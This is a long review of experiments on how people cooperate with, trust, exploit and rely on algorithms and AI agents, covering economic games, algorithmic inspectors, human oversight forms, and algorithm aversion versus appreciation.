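# How an algorithm's track record and visible human oversight affect cooperation with machines

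## The question, the terms and the games used to study it

Algorithms now rank job applicants, set the pay of delivery drivers, choose which tax returns an inspector opens and help decide who gets a place in a public programme. Most of these systems rely on the people they assess for honest answers, real effort and some restraint about gaming the rules. Psychologists, economists, computer scientists and management researchers have run experiments on how people treat machines, sometimes with little exchange between the fields. One question common to these fields is whether people behave better toward such a system, or toward other people it affects, when they know it has been accurate. Another is whether they behave better when they can see that a human supervises it.

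An algorithm's track record is what people have heard or seen of how often its past decisions were correct. Suppose a volunteer is writing a short appeal for a local food bank, and an AI system will score her writing, as in an experiment that Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*. She can spend two minutes on the appeal or ten. If she hears that the system's past scores nearly always identified the appeals that raised money, she may expect good writing to score well and put in more effort. The news may also make no difference, because she is writing to help the families who use the food bank and doesn't care about the score. If she learns instead that a staff member checks the scores, she might trust the scoring more, but she may also care what the staff member, who might read her appeal, thinks of her.

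### What people mean by trust

Researchers use the word "trust" for at least three different things, and some studies that appear to disagree probably measured different ones.

The first is the volunteer's belief about how well the system can tell a good appeal from a bad one. This belief can be called perceived accuracy, meaning how often she thinks the decisions are correct, whatever the true or stated rate. If she is told that the system is right nine times in ten, she may still privately think it is right only six times in ten. Trust in the stricter sense is an attitude influenced by such a belief. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people choose between AI advisors, defines it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. A person can rate a machine's judgement highly and still be unwilling to make herself vulnerable to it.

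People rely on an algorithm when they follow its advice or hand it a decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which covers how researchers measure trust and reliance, uses "trust" for the user's subjective perception and "reliance" for behaviour. It notes that someone may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. For example, a clerk with three hundred claims to clear by evening may follow software he thinks is mediocre. More reliance is not always better. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe appropriate reliance as accepting useful advice while keeping the ability to reject bad advice.

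Cooperation, unlike reliance, means giving something up or taking a risk so that a partner or a group gains. A driver who follows her navigation system gives up nothing and relies on it only for her own benefit, whereas a worker who stays late so that a shared project succeeds gives up an evening. Yasseri and colleagues also define cooperation by behaviour, as action that supports joint outcomes, and deliberately leave the motives open. A machine that returns a favour is carrying out a strategy, whether or not the person feels she now owes it something.

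The word "trust" has several meanings in this field. *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* (Liefooghe, Min and Aarts, 2023) uses "cooperative trust" for choices in a points game and counts the prisoner's dilemma (described below) as a kind of trust game. That usage is defensible, but a headline saying that people trust algorithms less could mean that they think algorithms are worse, that they ignore the advice, or that they risk fewer points on them. A good track record need not change all three.

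Prosocial behaviour is the widest term. In *Economic Games*, a guide for researchers, Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) apply it to all kinds of actions that benefit others, usually with some personal sacrifice. It covers sharing, helping, honest reporting and unpaid effort. When a highly accurate machine inspects the reports, however, a person may report honestly only because a lie would probably fail. An observer can't tell from the report alone whether the person is being decent or careful.

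### Users and decision subjects

The food bank uses the scoring system, while the volunteer is a decision subject, meaning someone affected by an algorithm's decision rather than someone who uses its advice. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) makes a similar distinction and adds that decision subjects generally cannot stop using the system. It also notes that research on trust in AI focuses mainly on users.

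In *We and It*, a review of 118 experimental studies, Chugunova and Sele (2020) sort the situations by who has the authority to decide. In some, a person receives advice from a machine but makes the final decision. In others, the two produce a result jointly, or the machine has the authority and may use it to make decisions about people.

An algorithm's track record matters differently to the people who use it and the people it assesses. A loan officer can compare past credit scores with who repaid, then follow or overrule the next score. If the record is good, the obvious response is to use the scores more. The applicant can't use or overrule the score. He controls only how candidly he fills in the form and whether he appeals. Accurate scoring helps him if he is a sound borrower, but if he was hoping for a lucky mistake, it gives him a new reason to shade his answers or go elsewhere.

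Liefooghe and colleagues adopt a definition of a trust situation in which the person who trusts voluntarily puts resources in another's hands, without formal safeguards. A taxpayer doesn't volunteer to have an algorithm select their return for audit. Applying results about users, who choose to rely on an algorithm, to decision subjects therefore assumes that this difference doesn't affect the results, and that assumption needs to be checked.

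### Who stands to gain

Good behaviour "toward a machine" often benefits someone other than the machine. This research includes at least four possible targets of that behaviour, and the food bank has a version of each.

A participant in an experiment can send a computer tokens or refuse to exploit it, but a program has no use for money. Experimenters therefore have to decide whether a real person receives the program's winnings or nobody does. If they don't tell participants which, participants will make their own assumptions.

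A person or organisation usually profits from the machine, such as an employer, an owner or the firm that sold the software. Somebody who slacks under an algorithmic manager costs the company money without affecting the algorithm. Co-workers can also be affected. The volunteer might help another volunteer with a clumsy sentence, and Abel and colleagues mention helping colleagues as a form of discretionary effort separate from the writing they measured. The effects can also reach third parties who may never encounter the system, such as the families who eat the food or the other taxpayers who cover what a dishonest one withholds.

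A finding about one of these targets may not hold for another. A man who keeps every token instead of sharing with a computer partner, reasonably thinking that nobody is there to receive them, might still write a careful appeal for hungry people. A volunteer who resents the automatic scoring might work for four minutes instead of ten, which would hurt the families, yet be perfectly fair to the same machine in a game with tokens.

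### Four games

Much of the evidence on cooperation comes from economic games, in which participants' choices determine how much they and others earn, usually in real money. Thielmann and colleagues think these real stakes are a large part of the method's value, because participants have to give up money to look generous, whereas anyone can claim to be generous on a questionnaire. A machine can be a player in any of the games below.

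In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum, decides how much to give to a second player and keeps the rest. Since the recipient cannot respond, a purely selfish dictator gives nothing, and a gift can't be an attempt to earn one in return. Researchers can also make the recipient a charity, which makes the game similar to an ordinary donation.

The trust game has two moves. The first player, the trustor, sends some of her tokens to the second, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the trustee then returns as much as he likes. Say both start with 10 tokens and the trustor sends all of hers. The trustee now has 40. If he returns 15, she ends with 15 and he with 25, so both have gained. If he returns nothing, she ends with nothing. The trustor's decision depends partly on what she expects the trustee to do, while the trustee is deciding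 how to treat someone who has already taken a risk.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns the most by defecting while the other cooperates, and the least by cooperating while the other defects. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, so two selfish players who meet once both defect, even though both would earn more if they both cooperated.

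The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each player receives an endowment and puts any part of it into a common pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and shares it out equally, whoever paid in. A player's payoff is

payoff = *e* − *g* + *m* × *G*

where *e* is the endowment, *g* the player's own contribution, *G* the group's total contribution including her own, and *m* the multiplier, which is what every player receives for each token in the pot. With four players, 10 tokens each and a multiplier of 0.4, the extreme cases come out as follows.

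| One player gives | Each of the other three gives | That player earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 14 |

The second row, for instance, is 10 − 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 16. Whatever the others do, a player earns 6 tokens more by giving nothing than by giving everything, because she gets back only 0.4 of each token she gives up. But all four players receive that 0.4, so the group gets 1.6 for each token. The player's interest conflicts with the group's whenever the multiplier is between 1/*N*, for a group of *N* players, and 1. Authors write the multiplier differently. Thielmann and colleagues multiply the pot first and then divide it among the players, so 0.4 in a group of four is 1.6 in their notation. Milinski (2026), in *Economic Games*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as their guide, describes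 a pot that doubles, which gives 0.5 per player in a group of four. From the top of the table to the bottom, the player's earnings also follow the order that defines a prisoner's dilemma.

Replacing some of the four players with computers whose winnings go to nobody reduces the total return to people. With one computer, a token in the pot yields 1.2 to people, which is still more than the token is worth. With two, it yields 0.8, so a player who cares a great deal about other people and nothing about computers should keep her tokens. Low contributions in a mixed group are therefore weak evidence of selfishness unless participants know where the machines' money goes.

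The games also differ in which motives they measure. Dictator giving reflects concern for the recipient and doesn't require predicting what the recipient will do. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, a player may hold back out of greed or because she expects the others to hold back, and a trustor's choice depends heavily on how much she expects to get back. Someone who defects against a computer may therefore not care about it, or may expect it to defect. Thielmann and colleagues recommend combining games, or variants of one game, to separate such motives.

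None of the four games has a correct answer, so a machine's past play in them doesn't show how accurate it is. A trustee that has returned half the money in nine rounds out of ten has what could be called a cooperative record, meaning what people know of how fairly or cooperatively a machine has acted toward others. To study a track record, experimenters have to add a decision that can be right or wrong, for example by letting an algorithm grade the players' work or identify free riders to be fined. The two kinds of record are easy to confuse, but a study of one is poor evidence about the other.

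### Three forms of human oversight

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the usual three levels of human oversight. A human in the loop approves each decision. A human on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions. A human over the loop sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. They match the first to high-stakes individual decisions such as bail or diagnosis, the second to busy queues such as fraud alerts, and the third to periodic audits. People who approve each decision can start rubber-stamping when the volume is high, monitors lose vigilance, and reviewers who look at averages are late to notice harm to one person.

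Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test for the boundary between in and on the loop. The test is whether the system would produce an effective decision if the human did nothing. If the decision needs her action to take effect, she is a "gate" and is in the loop, even when her approval is routine. If the process runs without her but she can redirect it, she is a "switch" and is on the loop. Baum and Laux have no separate "over the loop" category. They treat periodic review after the fact as delayed on-the-loop oversight, since it can change only later decisions.

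Labels for human oversight vary between sources. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC) uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" for the same arrangement. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name "human-in-command" as the third approach to oversight. What an experiment told its participants is therefore a better guide than the name it gave the condition.

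An announcement that "a person oversees the system" could describe any of the three forms of oversight, but for the volunteer they differ mainly in the chance that a person will look at her appeal. If a staff member must approve every score, someone will at least have her case in front of them. If the staff member steps in only when a score looks odd, probably nobody will look at it. If the staff member reviews the month's averages, the volunteer's score is only one of the numbers averaged.

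Visible human oversight is a person's power to review, correct or stop an algorithm's decisions, where the people affected know of that power. Its visibility is separate from its effectiveness. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, defines effectiveness by results: the human involvement must have a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. If a food bank employed a diligent reviewer whom no volunteer had heard of, its scores would improve, but no volunteer would write differently because of her. If it advertised a reviewer who signs everything unread, that reviewer could reassure volunteers as much as a diligent one would, because people affected by a system may wrongly assume a human operator will catch every error, as the EDPS warns.

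## How people treat machines when told only that they are machines

The baseline for judging the effect of a track record or a visible supervisor is how people treat a machine when they know little about it except that it is one. In many experiments, people cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine than with one they believe to be human. Researchers call this difference the machine penalty. It is defined by what people believe because experimenters often keep the partner's behavior roughly constant and change only the label.

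People may withhold cooperation from a machine because they expect it to treat them badly, in which case evidence that it behaves well should help. They may instead expect it to behave well and take advantage of that. The same evidence then wouldn't help and could reduce cooperation further, since a partner who is sure to cooperate is the easiest one to exploit.

### Expecting cooperation and not returning it

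*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments designed to tell these explanations apart. The participants were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each played one game, once, for real money, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. In the first four experiments, the researchers described the agent as developed to reason similarly to humans, which was accurate in the limited sense that they set it to imitate how people had played the same game.

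Their trust game was simpler than the version with tripled tokens. The first player could either end the game, which gave both players 30 points, or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first. They also used the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, in which both players choose at the same time. In Chicken, a player who defects against a cooperator earns the most, but both get nothing if both defect. In the Stag Hunt, a player who cooperates earns the most if the partner also cooperates and nothing otherwise, while a player who defects earns a smaller but safe amount.

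| Game and role | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI agent to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. The most telling result comes from the second players in the trust game, who already knew that their partner had cooperated when they made their choice. Three quarters of them cooperated in return when the partner was a person, but only a third did when it was an AI agent. First players, who had no chance to exploit anyone, trusted the agent as readily as they trusted a person.

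The evidence for the gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken is weaker. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, and got p-values of 0.028 and 0.025. Two-sided tests would roughly double these to about 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trust-game gap is far too large for the choice of test to matter.

The Stag Hunt tested whether people simply like beating machines. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperating partner earns 50 points instead of 100, but her partner gets nothing. A player who cared most about outscoring her partner would accept that loss. Few did, and the small drop in cooperation with AI agents was not statistically significant, so the desire to win probably isn't the main cause.

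In four follow-up experiments, the researchers told half the participants that the agent earned money for an institution it represented, and told the rest nothing about how it reasoned. People still exploited the agent in the trust game. The pattern was weaker in Chicken, and participants were generally more cooperative, perhaps because these sessions took place during the COVID-19 pandemic.

A trusting first player may only be pursuing her own gain, so exploiting her isn't quite exploiting kindness. For their ninth experiment, Karpus and colleagues designed a game in which the partner could cooperate only out of kindness. The participant moves first and can pass the decision to the partner, who can pass it back. Passing it back risks the partner's own money and can't earn the partner anything extra. If the partner does so, the participant either takes $2 and leaves nothing, or takes $1 and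 leaves $1. Among participants who reached this last step, 43% shared with a kind person and 22% with a kind AI agent. Those who took everything reported significantly less guilt when the partner was an AI agent.

Low guilt may have made it easier to exploit machines, which can't be hurt or give anyone an angry look. But participants reported their feelings after they had chosen and seen the outcome, so people who had already taken the money may instead have found it easier to excuse themselves when the loser was a program. Karpus and colleagues also consider an explanation that doesn't depend on guilt. When two people cooperate, each gives up a chance to gain at the other's expense, and each may feel that the other's sacrifice deserves one in return. People who think a machine merely carries out its objective may not see its cooperation as a sacrifice, and so may feel that they owe it nothing.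 This would fit another of the study's findings, that people who did cooperate with AI agents were more likely to give selfish reasons for it.

### A smaller gap in Japan

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played both games for the 2021 paper. In the trust game, 66% of Japanese second players returned a person's cooperation and 56% returned an AI agent's, compared with 75% and 34% in the United States. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese participants cooperated about as often with people (41%) as with AI agents (42%).

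The abstract describes exploitation as absent in Japan, but the data don't establish this. When the researchers pooled the second players in the trust game with everyone who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, 69% cooperated with people and 61% with AI agents. That difference is not significant, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it was real. There is stronger evidence that the gap was smaller in Japan than in the United States, though this difference between countries was significant only in the trust game and not in the prisoner's dilemma.

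Japanese participants also felt more guilt than Americans about exploiting an AI agent. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans reported average guilt of 0.7 after exploiting an AI agent, compared with 1.5 after exploiting a person. Japanese participants reported 2.5 after exploiting an AI agent and about the same after exploiting a person. Karpus and colleagues call this a correlation. They suggest that people in Japan may be readier to believe that robots have emotions, may worry more about their reputation even in front of a machine, or may be more likely to imagine a human who gains or loses through it. They did not test these explanations.

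### When ChatGPT decides for another person

In most of those games, nobody benefited from the AI agent's points. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), ChatGPT instead made a decision on behalf of a real participant, who kept the proceeds. Of the 3,552 people in the online experiment, 2,905 played the games and 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. The researchers collected ChatGPT's decisions before the experiment began, using an early version of the model.

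Participants played a trust game, a prisoner's dilemma, a Stag Hunt, an ultimatum game and a coordination game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 10 units of money and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In the coordination game, both players pick one of five planets and earn more if they pick the same one. In the treatments where participants knew who was deciding, they behaved as follows.

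| Decision | The other person decides | ChatGPT decides for that person |
|---|---|---|
| Sends money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most common planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but most are small. Each participant answered every question twice, once for the case where the other person decided and once for the case where ChatGPT did. This makes the comparison precise, since each person serves as their own control. It also shows participants the contrast, and some may have given two different answers because the question seemed to invite it.

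Neither having used ChatGPT before nor personalising it significantly reduced the effect. Some participants answered seven short questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT then decided in line with their answers. Their partners knew this but behaved no better.

The gap disappeared in a set of treatments where the other person could secretly hand the decision to ChatGPT, so participants didn't know who was deciding. Dvorak and colleagues summarised all the choices in an index of how far they raised the players' payoffs, which was 0.69 toward a known person, 0.65 toward ChatGPT and 0.71 when the decision-maker was unknown. Participants handed over 41% of their own decisions in these treatments and expected others to do the same, so they weren't simply overlooking the possibility of a machine.

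Cooperation did not fall when participants were unsure whether their partner was a machine, as it would have if people cooperated less in proportion to the chance of facing one. Participants seem to have given a partner who might be human the benefit of the doubt. This complicates the usual case for requiring firms to disclose when a machine is deciding. Such a rule gives people information they may be entitled to, but in this experiment participants treated the disclosed machine worst.

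### Pessimism or exploitation

Dvorak and colleagues can't pinpoint the cause of the adverse reactions, but tentatively suggest a general lack of trust. Their participants rated the AI as somewhat less trustworthy and cooperative than people, at 2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4. The part of the behavioural measures that reflects belief in the partner's kindness also fell. This explanation implies that people hold back because they expect worse treatment, whereas Karpus and colleagues found in 2021 that people held back even though they expected the same treatment from machines as from people.

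The two sets of data agree more than the two explanations do. In the trust game of Dvorak and colleagues, participants also returned less money when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust them. Pessimism can't explain this, because they were choosing what to return if ChatGPT had already trusted them. Participants also reported caring less about equality when the AI decided, and the researchers attribute the lower returns to this.

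In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, a purely selfish player should cooperate if she is confident that her partner will, so a drop in cooperation looks like doubt about the partner. Both research groups found that cooperation was six percentage points lower with machines than with people. The difference was significant for Dvorak and colleagues, who had almost 2,000 people answer for both kinds of partner. It was not significant for Karpus and colleagues, but with about 100 people in each group, they could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Their participants who expected an AI agent to cooperate were also less sure of their prediction than those who expected a person to.

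Both motives are probably at work, and the situation determines which one shows. At least in the United States, people often take money from a cooperative machine when they can do so safely. People are sometimes a little warier of a machine when they have to rely on its next move.

People exploited a trusting partner far less when that partner was ChatGPT. Returns fell by about 8%, whereas the share of Americans returning an AI agent's cooperation fell by more than half. One likely reason is that a real participant received ChatGPT's earnings, but the experiments also differ in country, design and how they described the machine, so the comparison can't show whether the earnings explain the gap.

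Participants' pessimism about ChatGPT was also only partly right. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt, so people who feared betrayal in those games were mistaken. In the trust game it often trusted others but returned little, so wariness about sending it money was reasonable. A record of cooperation might correct a mistaken fear, although whether it does so over repeated play is a separate question. But it gives people who already expect cooperation and plan to exploit it no reason to stop. A record of accuracy is even less relevant to both motives, because it doesn't show how a machine will share money.

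### Machines that set rules

It is fairly unusual for a machine to be a partner in a game. Many of the systems people deal with at work or in government services give instructions or check what people have declared. For these systems, the gap between how people treat machines and humans is less consistent.

In *AI versus humans as authority figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people obey a pointless rule when a machine has set it. Each of the 977 American participants saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second, and participants could press a button at any time to keep what was left. A rule, which nobody enforced, asked them to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus. This happened after 12 seconds, so obeying cost them $1.20. The researchers told half of the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and the other half that another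 user of the recruitment site had.

In the ChatGPT group, 64.3% of people obeyed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the human group. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that people would obey a human's rule more often. The difference was not significant, and they used an equivalence test to rule out a gap larger than 6.7 percentage points in either direction. The two groups also had nearly the same expectations about what other participants would do and what others would approve of.

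Participants followed ChatGPT's rule even though they felt less close to it than to fellow users. On a scale of closeness from 1 to 11, they placed ChatGPT at 3.9 and fellow users at 5.7. Their obedience therefore didn't come from seeing ChatGPT as a kind of person.

The task measures rule-following, not generosity toward the rule's author, so the result doesn't contradict the machine penalty, though it may often appear to. Breaking the rule harmed nobody, whether a person or a machine had set it, so participants had no partner to exploit and nobody to feel guilty about. Those who obeyed were respecting a rule or doing what they thought others did. Participants in both groups may also have seen the rule as the researchers' own. Those in the human group agreed only mildly that it had felt like something a real person had set, at 3.43 on a scale from 1 to 5. Suri and colleagues do show that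 a machine's instruction doesn't automatically carry less weight, but an employer shouldn't infer that staff who follow an algorithm's instructions will also put in unpaid effort for it.

### Machines that inspect

Inspection differs from rule-setting because the person being inspected may have something to hide. In *Evading the algorithm* (Mutzner, Oberhauser and colleagues, 2023), 300 people played taxpayers in a 45-round tax game. They believed they faced a human inspector for 15 rounds, a simple algorithm for 15 and a complex AI that mimicked human decisions for 15, in random order. In fact, all three inspectors followed the same preset sequences, which the researchers had taken from an earlier experiment.

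The label made a clear difference at first. In the first 15 rounds, participants evaded tax 34% of the time with the supposed human, 44% with the simple algorithm and 46% with the complex AI. In the last 15 rounds, the rates were 28%, 34% and 28%, so the gap with the supposed human had closed for the complex AI but not for the simple algorithm. However, the difference between the two machines in those final rounds was statistically weak.

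An evader gained 5 tokens if no inspection came and lost 10 if one did, while an honest report changed nothing. Evasion was therefore profitable on average only if the inspector checked fewer than one report in three. The preset sequences checked between about 40% and 60%, so each extra evasion lost tokens on average. The participants who evaded more often with a machine may have expected it to miss more, and then learned otherwise. They may also have minded cheating it less. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that people saw a greater risk of getting caught when the machine was described as complex, or that they gradually applied the same social habits to it as to a human inspector. Their design doesn't separate these two explanations, and only the second would mean that people treated the machine better.

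Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, kept the true chance of detection constant and varied whether participants knew it. Each of 170 students in Germany drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 from an urn and reported the number in private. The urn held 95 cards with a 2 and one of each other number, so the researchers could tell almost exactly who had lied. One winner in each session received €15 for every point reported, after a check by either the experimenter or a computer.

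The chance of a check rose with the number reported, and the chance of a penalty rose with the size of the lie. A student who drew a 2 and reported it honestly stood to win €30. If she reported a 6, the largest possible lie, she faced a 60% chance of a check and, if checked, a two-in-three chance of having her prize reduced to €15. She therefore had a 60% chance of €90 and a 40% chance of €15, which averages €60, twice the prize for an honest report.

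When students knew the rules for checking their reports, they lied about as often to the human checker (about 48%) as to the computer (49%), and by similar amounts. When the researchers kept the rules secret, students reported higher numbers to the computer. In that case, 47% reported a 6 to the computer and 21% to the human. The average report, including those from honest students, was 4.16 to the computer and 3.21 to the human.

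The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. The share of students who lied at all did not differ significantly between the four groups. The main test compared the size of lies only among students who had lied, 22 in one group and 17 in the other, and gave a p-value of 0.044. A few different decisions could have changed whether the result was significant. Secrecy also increased the size of lies told to the human checker, so the computer seems to have strengthened an effect that opaque rules have anyway.

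In all four groups, students considered humans more prone to error and more likely to use discretion than machines. Yet they were no more honest when a computer checked them than when a human did if the rules were open, and they were probably less honest if the rules were secret. A belief in accurate checking therefore does not seem to be enough to keep people honest. However, Protte and Mir Djawadi gave students no information about past accuracy, so a documented record might still have an effect that a general belief about machines does not.

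### How large and how general the gap is

A single average for the machine penalty would not be very useful, because it would mostly reflect which games researchers happen to have run. The largest gap among these experiments was 41 percentage points, for American second players who could exploit an AI agent's trusting move for a sure gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gap was 13 points for the Americans and 7 for the participants who faced ChatGPT, while the Japanese participants showed none. The gap was also close to zero for a rule whose violation harmed nobody.

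People's reluctance to trust machines appears less consistently across experiments than their readiness to exploit them. Dvorak and colleagues found that people sent money to ChatGPT less often than to people, but the first players in the 2021 experiments trusted AI agents as much as they trusted people. Suri and colleagues cite other trust games in which participants trusted the two equally, and one in which they trusted AI more. In another game they cite, participants sent ChatGPT 54% of their money on average, and still sent 41% after learning that it had instructions to act selfishly.

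People can also prefer a machine and still think less of its decisions. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) let people choose who would redistribute earnings among them, and over 60% chose an algorithm over a person. Yet participants rated the decisions made by people more favourably. By contrast, Mutzner and colleagues' participants thought the computer was a more objective and slightly fairer inspector but preferred to face a human. A survey of whether people would accept an algorithm therefore doesn't measure how they will behave once it is in place.

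Most participants were online workers in a handful of countries, or students, playing for a few dollars or a chance at a larger prize. The age of the data may also matter. Karpus and colleagues collected their American data before ChatGPT existed, and Dvorak and colleagues used one of its first versions. Suri and colleagues ran their experiment in December 2025 and found no gap, but they also used a different kind of task, so their result can't show whether people have begun to treat machines better.

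## How a record of past accuracy changes reliance on an algorithm

Most people in the experiments above knew nothing about how accurate the machine had been. Researchers have mainly studied how such knowledge affects reliance, by letting people choose between an algorithm's judgement and a person's, often their own. A record can affect that choice by changing how accurate people expect the next decision to be.

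### How far a record should move a belief

Suppose a clerk thinks that a piece of software is right about 80% of the time. Statisticians often represent such a belief with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of imagined past decisions, one for correct decisions and one for mistakes. Parameters of 8 and 2 give an expected accuracy of 8/10, and mean that the clerk holds this belief about as firmly as if he had already seen ten decisions. He then watches the software get 7 decisions right and 3 wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, he adds the new counts to the old ones:

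expected accuracy = (8 + 7) / (8 + 2 + 7 + 3) = 15/20 = 75%

A clerk whose belief was firmer, with parameters of 80 and 20, would end at 87/110, or 79%. Two people can therefore see the same record and reasonably disagree about the software.

When expectations are high, a mistake should also change them more than a success does. Starting from 8 and 2, one mistake lowers the clerk's estimate from 80% to 73%, while one correct decision raises it only to 82%. So a sharp loss of confidence after an error isn't in itself a sign of bias.

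The calculation is the same whether a person or a machine made the decisions. If the clerk has the same starting belief about a colleague and sees the same ten results, he should end at 75% for her too. If he starts with different beliefs, he can reasonably react differently. For example, if he had expected the colleague to be right only 60% of the time, with parameters of 6 and 4, her seven successes and three mistakes would raise his estimate to 65%. The same evidence would then lower his confidence in the software and raise his confidence in her, without any prejudice against machines. He might also expect her to learn from her mistakes, which would make them a poorer guide to her future work.

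Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people with this standard. Their 240 American participants used a simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan a trip and answer questions about pictures. After each answer, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right. To measure how firm each starting belief was, the researchers asked what the person would think after one correct answer and after one incorrect answer.

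Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies, so the clerk's estimate would end nearer to 78% than to 75%. Participants also chose each time whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and that choice depended mainly on how accurate they thought the AI was.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The best-known experiments on this question seemed to show a stronger and less reasonable reaction to errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the reaction in *Algorithm Aversion*. Algorithm aversion means choosing an algorithm less often, or valuing it less, than a human who is no more accurate.

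In the first of five studies, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. One group began by seeing a statistical model's forecasts for 15 students next to the true results. A second group made their own forecasts and saw the results, a third saw both their own and the model's, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on the model's forecasts for ten more students or on their own. Two later studies used a different task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. In the last study, participants chose between the model and another person.

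The model outperformed people in all five studies. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about states. Of the 741 participants who saw both the human's and the model's results, 83% saw the model do better. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who hadn't. Seeing a human's mistakes did not significantly reduce how often people chose the human. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only the participants who had seen the model do better, the drop in choosing the model remained significant in three of the four studies.

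Whether these people were irrational depends on what they expected beforehand. The most useful evidence comes from the largest study, in which 1,036 people ranked states.

| Average answer | Saw no forecasts | Saw only their own | Saw only the model's | Saw both | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the model would rank perfectly, out of 50 | 30.4 | 25.2 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| States they would rank perfectly themselves | 16.7 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
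| Confidence in the model, from 1 to 5 | 3.75 | 3.61 | 3.34 | 3.36 | |
| Confidence in themselves, from 1 to 5 | 2.92 | 2.78 | 2.83 | 2.90 | |

People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 states perfectly, five times as many as it did. Seeing it perform rightly lowered people's expectations, though they were still too high. Expectations of the model and of themselves both fell by about half, so much of the disappointment with the model seems to result from high initial expectations. Seeing only the model's forecasts also lowered people's expectations of themselves, probably because they realised how hard the task was.

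However, different starting beliefs don't explain everything. On the confidence scale, seeing a forecaster's results significantly lowered participants' ratings of the model but not of themselves. Some people also bet on the forecaster they thought was worse. Among those who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average and people's own $1.38, so someone who enjoyed betting on herself gave up only about 40 cents.

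Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported an apparently opposite result. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and the rest were told that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

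Logg and colleagues measured the weight people gave the advice as the share of the distance they moved from their first guess toward it. Someone who guessed 143 pounds, saw advice of 163 and changed the guess to 152 gave the advice a weight of 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when the same advice was labeled as coming from a person. People also gave algorithmic advice more weight when they forecast romantic attraction and the popularity of songs. Other researchers who were asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected algorithm aversion.

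The two papers conflict much less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants saw no record of errors, and neither did Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, who, as Logg and colleagues point out, chose the model more often than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 paper was about how seeing errors affects an initially good opinion, but later authors often cited it as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. Appreciation of algorithms also weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security experts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

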